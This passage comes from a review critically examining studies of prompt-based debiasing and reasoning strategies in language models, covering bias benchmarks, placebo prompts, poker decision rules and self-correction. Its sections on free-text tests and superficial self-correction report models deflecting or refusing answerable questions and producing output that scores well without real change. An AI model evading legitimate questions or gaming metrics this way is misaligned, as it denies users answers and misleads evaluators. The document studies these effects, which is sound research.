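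StereoSet also compares sentences. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one, a man and a woman arrive late to a board meeting, and the model is asked which of them was the secretary. When the scene doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is that there isn't enough information. WinoBias and WinoGender test whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. The table gives bias scores for Llama-3.1-8B, calculated from the published results. The last column shows Self-Debias, one of the eleven earlier methods. It has a model explain or redo its answer to reduce stereotyping, but uses none of the five procedures.

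| Benchmark | Unmodified model | Fine-tuning alone | Guided revision | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 15.2 | 14.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| StereoSet | 8.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| BBQ | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| WinoBias | 27.7 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 16.9 |
| WinoGender | 19.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 20.0 |

Most of the reduction in bias came from revision. The researchers also resampled the test items to see which changes were larger than expected by chance. They treated BBQ's ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately, which gave 18 comparisons across the three models. Guided revision clearly reduced bias in 13 of them and increased it in one. Fine-tuning alone clearly reduced it in two and increased it in one, and the drop on BBQ shown in the table mostly disappears in this analysis. Combining fine-tuning with revision gave the best average rank on Llama-3.1-8B, while revision alone ranked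 first on the two larger models. Revision roughly doubles the time per question because the model has to answer twice.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B only on gender examples also reduced its bias on other dimensions, such as age and religion. The abstract gives the largest reduction as 14.8 percent, but the introduction gives it as 14.8 percentage points. Percent is almost certainly right, because the chart of these results shows percentage reductions relative to the unmodified model. A 14.8% reduction from a bias score of 15.2 is only about 2 points.

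### No room to write the steps

On the five main benchmarks, the model had no chance to work through the three steps before answering. According to the appendix, the researchers gave the model the prompt and then measured the probability it assigned to each answer option or sentence. In guided revision, the model did write a first answer, but only before it saw the procedure. For the revised answer, the researchers again measured probabilities, directly after the instruction.

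The gains on these benchmarks therefore show that the instruction affects the answer (S affects Y) with no written reasoning in between. The network might carry out some equivalent of the three steps internally, but the results can be explained without assuming that it does. Although the finding is useful to anyone who wants less biased answers, it isn't evidence that models become fairer by reasoning through the steps in writing.

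The sentence benchmarks are also weak evidence because of how they are scored. A model that picked between the two sentences at random would score 50 on CrowS-Pairs, which counts as perfect. Any prompt that disturbs the model's usual preferences could therefore move the score towards 50, even if the prompt has nothing to do with stereotypes.

### Five procedures with nearly the same result

The five procedures had similar scores on Llama-3.1-8B, as did a version that let the model choose among them. Counter-stereotypical imaging and positive contact did slightly better, but the differences among the procedures were small compared with their improvement over the unmodified model. Raj and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from "the cognitive framing as a whole" rather than from any one procedure.

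This could mean that the procedures all work for the same reason. All five direct attention away from the group and towards something that doesn't fit the stereotype, and the two slightly better ones use a concrete counterexample. If so, positive contact would work even though the model has no memories, because an invented colleague is as good a counterexample as a real one.

But the close scores could equally mean that the contents of the steps hardly matter. Whichever procedure it includes, the revision prompt also warns that the input may contain or trigger bias, shows the model its first answer and tells it to remove the bias. Those parts might be enough by themselves. The lack of written steps supports this reading. If the prompt has no worked example and the model never writes about Jamie, the respected non-binary executive in the training examples, then a counterexample of that kind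 can't have changed its answer, and only the wording of the instruction could have.

Self-Debias prompts models to stereotype less without using the psychological procedures, so comparing it with guided revision is a rough test of whether those procedures matter. On both sentence benchmarks, it brought all three models about as close to the unbiased score as guided revision did. On BBQ, it did worse than guided revision with the smallest model and better with the two larger ones. Guided revision did better on WinoBias and WinoGender with every model, so the procedures may help when a model has to decide whom a pronoun refers to. But the two methods also differ in wording and length, which could produce the same advantage.

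A placebo prompt would better distinguish between the readings. It could keep the warning, the second pass and three labelled steps, but have the model check punctuation. None of the study's conditions, including those in the appendices, uses such a prompt. Until someone runs that comparison, the second reading is safer because it assumes less.

### What happens in free text

Raj and colleagues also ran two tests in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote open-ended responses. In one, GPT-5.5 rated 50 responses per method for harm on a scale from 0 to 6, and for refusal or deflection on a scale from 0 to 2. The unmodified model averaged 0.96 for harm and 0.10 for deflection. Putting the steps in the prompt cut harm to 0.08, but deflection rose to 1.90, meaning the model had more or less stopped answering. Fine-tuning combined with revision had much the same effect. Fine-tuning alone left deflection at 0.10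 but reduced harm only to 0.76.

In the other test, the model completed sentences about how people were regarded or what work they did. A classifier labelled 6,000 completions per method. Including steps in the prompt lowered the share of negative descriptions from 10.7% to 5.6%. Guided revision, the best method on the benchmarks, lowered it only to 10.3%, because it reduced negative descriptions in sentences about respect but increased them from 0.5% to 7.5% in sentences about occupations.

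*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models asked to address social bias often gave evasive answers, which the usual metrics did not detect. Evasion could also explain an odd result in *Debias It Yourself*. With a worked example in the prompt, all three models scored exactly 0 on both parts of the BBQ bias benchmark. A model could get that score by always choosing "not enough information", even though many of the questions have a definite answer.

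Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models process social cues differently or have become better at producing output that scores well. They count the models' steady accuracy on science and common-sense questions as indirect evidence that the models aren't merely suppressing biased answers. That evidence is weak, because a model could become evasive about social groups and still answer science questions accurately.

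### Asking "could you be wrong?"

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, uses a much shorter procedure that is closely related to considering the opposite. After ChatGPT-4o has answered, he asks it "could you be wrong?" He argues that a model has often learned the relevant counter-evidence but uses it only if prompted to write it down.

Hills gives three demonstrations. In the first, ChatGPT had to assign words to Sara or John, and gave Sara the home and family words and John the career words. Asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. In the second, it answered a medical question about a fictional disease as if the disease were real, then pointed out that it appeared to be fictional. In the third, it explained why too much choice puts people off, and mentioned only after the follow-up that the effect is disputed. A meta-analysis of 50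 experiments had found an average effect of virtually zero. Hills ran each case more than ten times with consistent results.

These examples show that the question draws out useful information, but they provide little evidence about whether it improves answers. After the first follow-up, ChatGPT offered to revise the list but left it unchanged. Every demonstration also begins with a flawed or incomplete answer, so a model that says "Yes, I could be wrong" after any answer would look just as perceptive in these three cases. To test whether the question improves answers, one would also have to ask it after correct answers and count how many the model abandons.

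Hills connects the question to research on the "crowd within," in which a person makes a second estimate and averages it with the first. Jhang uses a related format, asking for five weighted estimates in a single response. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 found statistically supported effects in the predicted direction. Only one of those effects exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. Averaging helps people because their second estimate is partly independent of the first. Jhang's five estimates depend on one another, so the procedure may lose that benefit.

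### Prompts that help one bias and worsen another

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing instructions on four families of bias in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each effect below is the score under the debiasing prompt minus the score under the biased prompt.

| Family | Example | Effect of the debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the first option listed | +40.5% on independence from position |
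| Social | Filling gaps with stereotypes | +5.9% accuracy |
| Information processing | Preferring a product because of its place in the order | About −1% |
| Judgement | Anchoring, sunk costs | −4.4% accuracy |

The largest gain is in position bias, which a model can reduce without getting better at solving the problems. When told that the order of the options means nothing, it can pick the first one less often. The social bias result has a similar weakness, since "cannot be determined" is the correct answer to the ambiguous questions, and any general push towards caution would raise the score. On judgement problems, where a model can't raise its score just by shifting its answers in one direction, the instructions made performance worse.

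Kraishan's results suggest one reason for the harm. Of the six biases in that study, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people. Four others, including framing and escalating commitment to a failing course, ran in the opposite direction in all seven models, though with only five items per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. If a model is already too quick to abandon a failing course, warning it about the human tendency to persist will push it further from the right answer. Both studies drew their judgement problems from the same benchmark, so this may well explain part of the harm, but nobody has tested this directly.

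The same method can succeed in one study and fail in another, even on a single benchmark. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male than when it is female, and averaged the size of that difference over 40 occupations in WinoBias. The average for Llama 3 8B was 27.8%. The two versions of Self-Debias raised it slightly, to 29.0% and 29.6%, whereas Raj and colleagues found that Self-Debias reduced bias on WinoBias considerably. The conflict could be due to the studies' different Llama releases, their different measures, or the fact that Sivakumar's team read the answer from generated text instead of comparing the probabilities of the options. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* also found that results varied by setting.

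Two other kinds of prompt did reduce the bias of Llama 3 8B. One asked the question first with neutral placeholders and then with the original words, which lowered the average to 5.7%. The other stated the reverse of the stereotype, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, and lowered it to 9.3%. To check whether any extra sentence would do the same, Sivakumar and colleagues also tried irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive", which left the average at 28.9%. So the content of the added sentence mattered here, but it offset the bias without requiring the model to reason in any particular way. Neither prompt worked equally well on all four models tested.

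The paper's main claim is that a model's existing biases persist after prompting, because the patterns of bias across occupations before and after prompting correlate at 0.94 or higher. But this correlation does not measure the size of the bias, so a prompt could halve the bias for every occupation and leave the correlation at 1. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average bias of Llama 3 8B, while the correlation stayed at 0.97 or above.

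### Superficial self-correction

Earlier research tried to settle this question by looking inside the model. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied moral self-correction, in which a model gets a general instruction, such as to avoid stereotypes, but no feedback about its particular mistake. They measured how closely the hidden states of Mistral 7B, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, resembled those produced by biased or toxic text.

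The instructions improved the answers but barely changed the hidden states. On the toxicity task, the similarity score fell from about 1.03 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2. In 87% of 300 sampled cases, the model also kept the toxic phrase over repeated rounds and added harmless text after it. One response repeated an insult about a football team and then added that many people had found the statement insensitive. Liu and colleagues proposed that moral self-correction is superficial because the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a better answer without removing the immoral content from its internal states.

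The behavioural evidence is more convincing than the internal measurements. When the researchers put the correct answer into the instruction, the model answered perfectly, yet the measured immorality remained. The measure evidently misses much of what determines the answer. Even so, small differences in it predicted with about 88% to 98% accuracy whether one instruction would fix an error that another had left. Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023 without safety training, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

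Later work has not settled on one interpretation. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes from behaviour and hidden states that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts the hypothesis that self-correction is superficial, asks why it works anyway, and presents its results as further support for that hypothesis. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the prompts steer hidden states along interpretable directions. A simple version of the superficial reading is harder to defend if the instruction changes the model's internal representations in this way.

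Such a shift may still mean very little. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell biased from debiased hidden states, and it was right more than 99% of the time. They then realised that it was detecting the debiasing instruction itself, even in early layers that do little processing of meaning. When they matched the prompts in structure, accuracy was still 94% to 100%, but the prompts still differed in whether they included an instruction to trust the bias. Pushing hidden states away from the direction associated with bias reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Pushing them in random directions also reduced bias, and the directions learned from the data did only 1.6% better.

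## Whether models carry out the strategy they are given

If a model never carries out a strategy, the strategy can't have changed its answer, although the instruction may still have changed it in another way. Checking this takes care, because a model can carry out only part of a strategy. Suppose the prompt asks for reasons why the figure of 2,500 fjords might be wrong. A model that writes "let me consider the opposite" and then continues as before has only named the strategy. It executes the strategy if it gives actual reasons against 2,500, and it concludes from the strategy if its estimate follows from those reasons.

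### Instructions about form

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether six open reasoning models follow instructions about their reasoning. They paired each of 300 questions with one of six instructions: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, use only capital letters, avoid commas, write in JSON (a structured data format) or end with a set disclaimer. On average, 15.6% of the reasoning texts complied, compared with 57.3% compliance when the instruction applied to the response after the reasoning instead.

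In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out 10 + 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. It broke the limit at the start by restating the instruction. Compliance was lower on harder sets of questions. When the researchers pointed out a failure and let the model try again, every model still complied less than 45% of the time.

These instructions concern format and language more than method. A model can follow a strategy such as considering the opposite in any language, with or without commas, so failing to write in capitals doesn't show that it would ignore a reasoning strategy. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, came slightly closer to testing method by telling models to begin their reasoning with a fixed sentence, in one version a promise to verify their understanding of the question before solving it. Most of the open models they tested failed to do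 this reliably, and writing the sentence would not show that a model had carried out the strategy it named.

Newer work suggests that training can fix much of this. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, found the points where Qwen3-32B's reasoning broke an instruction and trained the model on corrections that averaged less than two tokens. Its compliance on the ReasonIF benchmark rose from 13% to 97%. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, report that the open model GLM-5.2 follows about half of such instructions without extra training. They also report that instructions can make compliant words more likely even when a model doesn't write them, so a failure to comply doesn't show that the instruction had no effect.

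### Strategies for logic puzzles

Prompts have had more success with actual methods of reasoning. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, used puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. In one of them:

- A: if C tells the truth, then B is a liar.
- B: A tells the truth if and only if C is a liar.
- C: A tells the truth.

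Supposition following means assuming something and looking for a contradiction. If C is a liar, for example, C's statement is false, so A is a liar too. But A's statement only makes a claim about the case where C tells the truth, so it counts as true, and a liar can't have made it. C must therefore tell the truth, so A does too, and B is a liar. Chain construction derives each step from the statements or from earlier steps. The other two strategies are compound, which combines several relationships into intermediate conclusions, and concatenation, which merges statements into one.

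The researchers defined a strategy in each prompt and listed its steps. They labelled 100 responses to each prompt by hand, along with 100 responses to a prompt that named no strategy. R1-Distill in the table is a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Strategy | Phi-4, not instructed | Phi-4, instructed | R1-Distill, not instructed | R1-Distill, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88% | 99% | 64% | 81% |
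| Chain construction | 12% | 61% | 11% | 53% |
| Compound | 12% | 81% | 34% | 78% |
| Concatenation | 17% | 55% | 2% | 32% |

Every strategy became more common when the prompt asked for it. This result differs from that of *ReasonIF*, perhaps partly because models already use these strategies some of the time but hardly ever reason in capital letters.

The percentages make the labels look more precise than they are. The annotation rules treat words such as "suppose" and "link" as strong signs of particular strategies, so some responses may have been counted as using a strategy because they repeated words from the prompt. The rule for chain construction, that each step should lead logically to the next, would also fit many solutions that use another strategy.

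Even if the labels are right, following the strategies hardly changed how often the models were correct. Phi-4 solved 47.2% of the puzzles without a prescribed strategy and between 45.1% and 49.0% with one. R1-Distill solved 63.4% without one and between 61.4% and 63.0% with one. In the notation used earlier, S affected M but showed little sign of affecting the accuracy of Y.

Zhang and colleagues still see potential in the strategies, because for 82.9% of the puzzles, at least one of the four prompts led Phi-4 to the right answer. They infer that a model able to choose the best strategy for each puzzle would do much better. But the models' output varies randomly between attempts, so four attempts with the same prompt would also solve more puzzles than one.

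### A decision rule for poker

Poker allows a stricter test, because a researcher can check a decision against the numbers that supposedly led to it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves. The study uses equity, which is a hand's estimated chance of winning, and pot odds, which are the amount needed to call (match the current bet) divided by the size of the pot after the call. If a player must add 10 chips to call and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167.

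For each decision, a program estimated equity from 500 simulated deals and applied a reference rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. This rule gives every decision a fixed standard, though it isn't optimal poker. Each of three models played 200 hands with four different prompts, one per seat. The table shows how often their actions matched the reference.

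| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well, no reasoning requested | 53.1% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Think step by step | 61.0% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| Play in a tight, aggressive style | 55.5% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Apply the decision rule | 54.6% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Putting the rule in the prompt did not reliably increase models' adherence to it. Of the four prompts, the rule prompt produced the lowest adherence in Flash-Lite and the highest in DeepSeek-Reasoner, though the differences among prompts for DeepSeek-Reasoner were not statistically significant.

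This is weak evidence that the models failed to follow the rule, for two reasons. First, the prompt told models to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, but the reference counted a call as wrong if the margin was above 0.05, so a model could follow the prompt exactly and still be marked wrong. Second, the rule prompt told models to reply with only the action, so Haiku and Flash-Lite could not write out the comparison, much as the models in *Debias It Yourself* could not write out the debiasing steps.

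### A call where the rule implied a raise

Wang also ran a version without either problem. The prompt gave the same thresholds as the reference and asked for four labelled lines before the action: equity, pot odds, the rule and the decision. In one logged hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It then correctly restated the rule, including the instruction to raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05. Its equity was well above the resulting threshold of 0.217, but Haiku decided to call, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents."

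Haiku named the strategy and carried out its calculations, but based its decision on something else. The decision may still be sensible poker, since the rule ignores a lot that good players consider.

Over 150 hands, Haiku's action differed from the reference in 731 of the 1,928 decisions with usable output. Wang could classify 653 of these errors. Wang counted an error as a wrong input if the stated equity was more than 0.15 from the simulated value, and as a misapplied rule if the inputs were plausible but the decision didn't follow from them. The rest were close to a threshold. A second run used DeepSeek-Reasoner.

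| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Errors classified | 653 | 466 |
| Wrong input | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious, with the model calling, checking or folding where its own numbers implied a raise. Wang argues that a model unable to compare the numbers would have made mistakes in both directions. That holds only if the rule implied a fold or a call often enough for bold mistakes to be possible. When the call is small relative to the pot, the rule usually implies a raise, and any other move is more cautious. The margins are better evidence that arithmetic wasn't the problem, since the stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising.

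If hedging overrides the rule, telling the model not to hedge should help. Wang added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. But the instruction also required the model to raise above the threshold "even with a weak-looking hand". Nearly all the misapplications were failures to raise, so a general push towards raising could have produced the same improvement without making the model better at following the rule. Testing this would require checking whether the model still folds when the rule implies a fold.

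DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied the rule, so not all models have this problem. But it writes a long chain of thought before the labelled lines, and may have chosen an action before filling them in. About four-fifths of its larger errors in equity were underestimates. An equity that is too low makes a cautious action look consistent with the rule, so the same caution that led Haiku to override the rule may have lowered some of DeepSeek's estimates. The error counts can't distinguish this from ordinary misjudgement of the cards.

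### Finding the conclusion in the text

The poker study also shows how easily a measurement method can make reasoning look unfaithful. Wang measured how often a model's action differed from its stated decision. One program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the decision. With this method, the mismatch rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. When another program read the decision from an explicit tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

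Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the phrase search. Players weigh several actions before choosing one, and the search often picked up an action that the player had only mentioned. It also found a decision in only about half of Haiku's responses, compared with 95% for the tag. Other studies that extract conclusions from free text may have the same problem, especially if the text discusses alternatives, as it must when the strategy is to consider the opposite.

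The low figure doesn't establish much about reasoning either, because the tag comes just before the action and a model only has to repeat a word it has just written. In the logged hand, Haiku wrote "call" and then called, so it would have passed a check of that step alone.

### Correct calculations and different choices

Researchers had already described something similar as the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as being able to write down the right algorithm for a problem but not execute it correctly. The term also covers cases in which a model calculates correctly and then acts on something else, as Haiku did.

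Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this with Gemma2 27B, a model that repeatedly had to choose among buttons with unknown average payouts. The prompt asked it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus for having been tried rarely. The model should then press the button with the highest score. Its written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, which defeats the purpose of the bonus. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

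Smaller models failed at an earlier stage. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar task with three options, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps. When its reasoning was correct, it chose the matching option 41.6% of the time, not far above the one in three expected by chance. A version trained as a paper-reading agent did so 50.3% of the time.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a gap between models' beliefs and actions in strategic games, even when the model had already stated its estimate. Showing that a model has the right information when it answers therefore doesn't establish that it acts on that information. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) warns that many comparisons combine "did not know" and "knew but did not act" in one number, because they judge the model against a reference policy that had information the model lacked. The two failures need different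 remedies. In the logged hand, for example, better estimates of equity would not have changed Haiku's decision.

### Reviews that miss the error

A model can also complete every step of a procedure without achieving the procedure's purpose. Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to draft a response, review the draft against a requirement in the prompt (such as not using a certain word), and revise it if the review found a violation. Before training, the model never completed this procedure when instructed to. Afterwards, it did so in 92% of responses.

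But the reviews missed most of the errors. Of 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, the model flagged and revised only 18%. It succeeded in 62% of those revisions, so the procedure repaired about 11% of the faulty drafts. A study that checked only for a draft, a review and a final version would have reported almost full compliance.

The instruction still helped with the kinds of requirement used in training. On prompts with a single requirement of this sort, the trained model met it 89% of the time without the instruction and 96% with it. On other kinds of requirement, it succeeded 93% of the time without the instruction and 91% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model seems to have learned to review for particular mistakes more than to review in general, which resembles the transfer problem in people.

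### Executed strategies and correct solutions

If carrying out a strategy matters, models should do it better in solutions that reach the correct answer. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, using three models and 100 competition problems. Each prompt included up to five hints taken from solutions to similar problems. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the model had carried out each strategy correctly, attempted it incorrectly, only mentioned it or not used it. GPT-5.1 was told not to rely on keywords, so this is a better check than searching for the strategy's name.

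Correct solutions contained more correctly executed strategies than incorrect solutions did, and were more likely to contain at least one. The difference was larger for bigger models. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that their hints work because models can execute them.

The correlation between executing a strategy and solving the problem doesn't show whether the hints affected the answers, partly because the definition of execution includes success. A strategy counted as correctly executed only if it contributed substantively to a valid solution. Incorrect solutions rarely contain much that meets this standard, so correct and incorrect solutions would differ in measured execution even if the hints had no effect.

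The difficulty of the problems could also produce the correlation, since a model is more likely both to apply a given technique properly and to get the right answer when the problem is easy. A model may also be given a technique it would have used anyway. One of the paper's examples asks for the perimeter of a square inscribed in a circle of radius 1, with a hint to use the relation between the circle's diameter and the square's diagonal. The diagonal is 2, so each side is √2 and the perimeter is 4√2. It's hard to see how a model would solve this without that relation, even if it hadn't seen the hint.

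The comparison between prompts with and without hints is stronger evidence that the hints help. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 67.3% to 74.0% with hints selected by Liang and colleagues' method. But the gain doesn't show that the model improved by carrying out the strategies, and the researchers deliberately count a hint as effective even if the model doesn't follow it step by step.

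Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues found that some habits of reasoning, such as checking whether a method applies to the problem, were associated with correct answers, but noted that this doesn't establish cause. They then edited the reasoning itself, as other researchers have done with the rubrics and checklists that models fill in.

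## Experiments that replace a strategy's content and keep its form

Researchers can also leave the model's reasoning alone and replace the instruction with a placebo prompt, which keeps the strategy's form and length but not its relevant content. For example, if a strategy has the model list three reasons its first answer might be wrong, the placebo could have it list three facts about the question's wording.

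Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 60% of questions correctly with no strategy, 70% with the strategy and 69% with the placebo.

- Total effect: 70 − 60 = 10 points
- Effect of form: 69 − 60 = 9 points
- Effect of content: 70 − 69 = 1 point

A study without the placebo would credit the strategy with all ten points.

The last subtraction shows whether the content of the instruction matters, but not whether that content works through the written reasoning. The written text could matter even when the content doesn't, because a placebo makes the model write more, and the extra text may include useful reasoning that the prompt didn't request.

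If each prompt had its own 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the one-point difference would run from about −5 to +7 points, so content could still account for more than half of the ten-point gain. To show that the strategy and the placebo are equivalent, researchers have to choose in advance a margin too small to matter, such as 2 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within it. At these accuracies, that would take about 4,000 questions per prompt, even if the two scores came out identical. Giving both prompts the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

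### Household tasks

ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, has a model alternate between written thoughts and actions. Its developers claimed that the thoughts help the model break down a goal, track its progress and decide what to do next. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this claim in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet. A ReAct prompt for this game contains two worked examples of the same kind of task. In one example, the thoughts list likely places for a spray bottle and, once the bottle is found, note that the next step is to take it.

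The placebo version replaced the thoughts in the examples with a popular prompting phrase that contained no information about the task. Two hindsight-only versions included two failed actions in their examples, with or without an explanation of the failure, and gave no guidance on what to do next. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Original thoughts | Placebo | Failed actions | Failed actions, explained |
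|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 30.0 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance does not come from the content of the thoughts. The GPT results support this conclusion, but Claude completed only 18 of 60 tasks with the placebo, down from 34, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Lost guidance doesn't fully explain the drop, because Claude did almost as well as before with the unexplained failures, which gave no guidance about the next step. The placebo phrase itself may have lowered Claude's performance.

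The placebo also left the actions in the examples intact, so a model could still copy them. When both examples showed a different household task, success fell to between 0% and 6.6% for all four models. The prompt's content therefore mattered a lot, but for the GPT models most of the useful content was in the demonstrated actions. All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

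### Relevant and random examples

In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) borrowed from psychology the idea that people often approach a new problem by recalling a similar one. Their prompt tells the model to recall several relevant problems, solve them, and then solve the one at hand. One task was to find the probability that both pilots get fish when six crew members receive three steak and three fish meals at random. GPT-3.5 made up three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container, solved them, and then correctly calculated 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5. The method beat both a plain instruction to think step by step and hand-written worked examples, with an average gain of 4%. Yasunaga and colleagues attributed the gain to examples tailored to each problem.

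In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) kept the prompt almost unchanged but asked for random examples instead of relevant ones. Some versions asked for random problems of the same type, some for any other type, and some for biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent.

| Examples the model had to write | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Five other reasoning tasks |
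|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Random, same type | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, other types | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

In mathematics, every kind of random example did better than relevant ones. The model's relevant examples were much closer in meaning to the question than its random ones, so it had not simply ignored the instruction. On the other tasks, which included logic, word sorting and reasoning about time, relevant examples did best on average, by 1.5 to 6.8 points.

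Qin and colleagues argue that the correctness of the examples matters more than their relevance. They checked 50 examples of each kind that the model had written for competition problems. It had solved 62% of the relevant examples correctly and 86% of the random mathematics problems, probably because the relevant ones were harder. They then took the examples from the model's output, replaced the answers with mostly correct ones from GPT-4, and put the corrected examples in a new prompt. Accuracy improved for every kind of example they tested.

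The corrected examples also suggest that relevance does matter. With GPT-4's answers, accuracy on competition mathematics was 44.4% for relevant examples and 40.0% for random mathematics problems. The difference could be due to chance, but perhaps relevance had helped all along and the extra mistakes in the relevant examples had hidden the benefit. Correctness may matter less than the paper suggests, because replacing the answers with random numbers lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by only 1 to 4 points.

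The study also didn't test the models without examples. Qin and colleagues relied on the original paper for that comparison, so we can't tell from their data how much of the gain remains with random examples, or whether there was any gain with their version of GPT-3.5. They repeated the school mathematics test on Llama 2 and Llama 3, and random examples again beat relevant ones.

Earlier work changed the logic of worked examples. Chain-of-thought prompting originally relied on a few examples with written steps, and its developers held that these steps guide the model to reason. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues reported in 2023, in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, that examples with invalid logic helped about as much as valid ones. The model's own reasoning could still determine its answer, however. An invalid example still shows the model that it should write out steps, what they should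 look like and how to present the answer, and the model may then reason validly about the new question.

### A scientist's method for writing code

In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) ran a placebo test that included a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strategy was a set of reusable programming instructions based on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances when scientists try to refute their own hypotheses. Under these instructions, the model had to treat its program as a conjecture, design severe tests for it and revise it before answering.

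One control kept the Popperian headings but removed the procedure under them. A placebo control was about as long as the full instructions and contained general advice on good programming. İşcan scored the programs by running them on a large set of automated tests. The second model, from the Qwen family, has only 0.5 billion parameters, and a problem counted as solved if any of the model's eight attempts passed.

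| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Small Qwen model, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Placebo | 96.9% | 54.3% |
| Headings only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Full instructions | 95.7% | 56.7% |

The small model's programming score rose by 22 points with the full instructions, 19.5 with the placebo, and 22 with the headings alone. The detailed Popperian procedure therefore added little or no benefit that the experiment could detect.

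İşcan decided in advance to count two prompts as equivalent if the confidence interval for their difference lay within 5 points of zero. All the comparisons for Claude met this standard. However, Claude already solved 95.1% of the problems without instructions, so even a strategy that eliminated every remaining mistake would have raised its score by only 4.9 points, which is within the margin.

The small model had plenty of room to improve, but its results did not meet the standard. The interval for the full instructions minus the placebo ran from −4.3 to +9.2 points, so the content could raise the score by about nine points or lower it by about four. The model solved 93 of 164 problems with the full instructions and 93 with the headings. With each prompt it solved 12 problems that it missed with the other, and the interval for the difference ran from −6.1 to +6.1 points. İşcan therefore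 describes these prompts as not separating, and avoids calling them equivalent. Small samples can also make a difference look large. In a pilot with seven problems, the full instructions led by 14 points, a difference of one problem.

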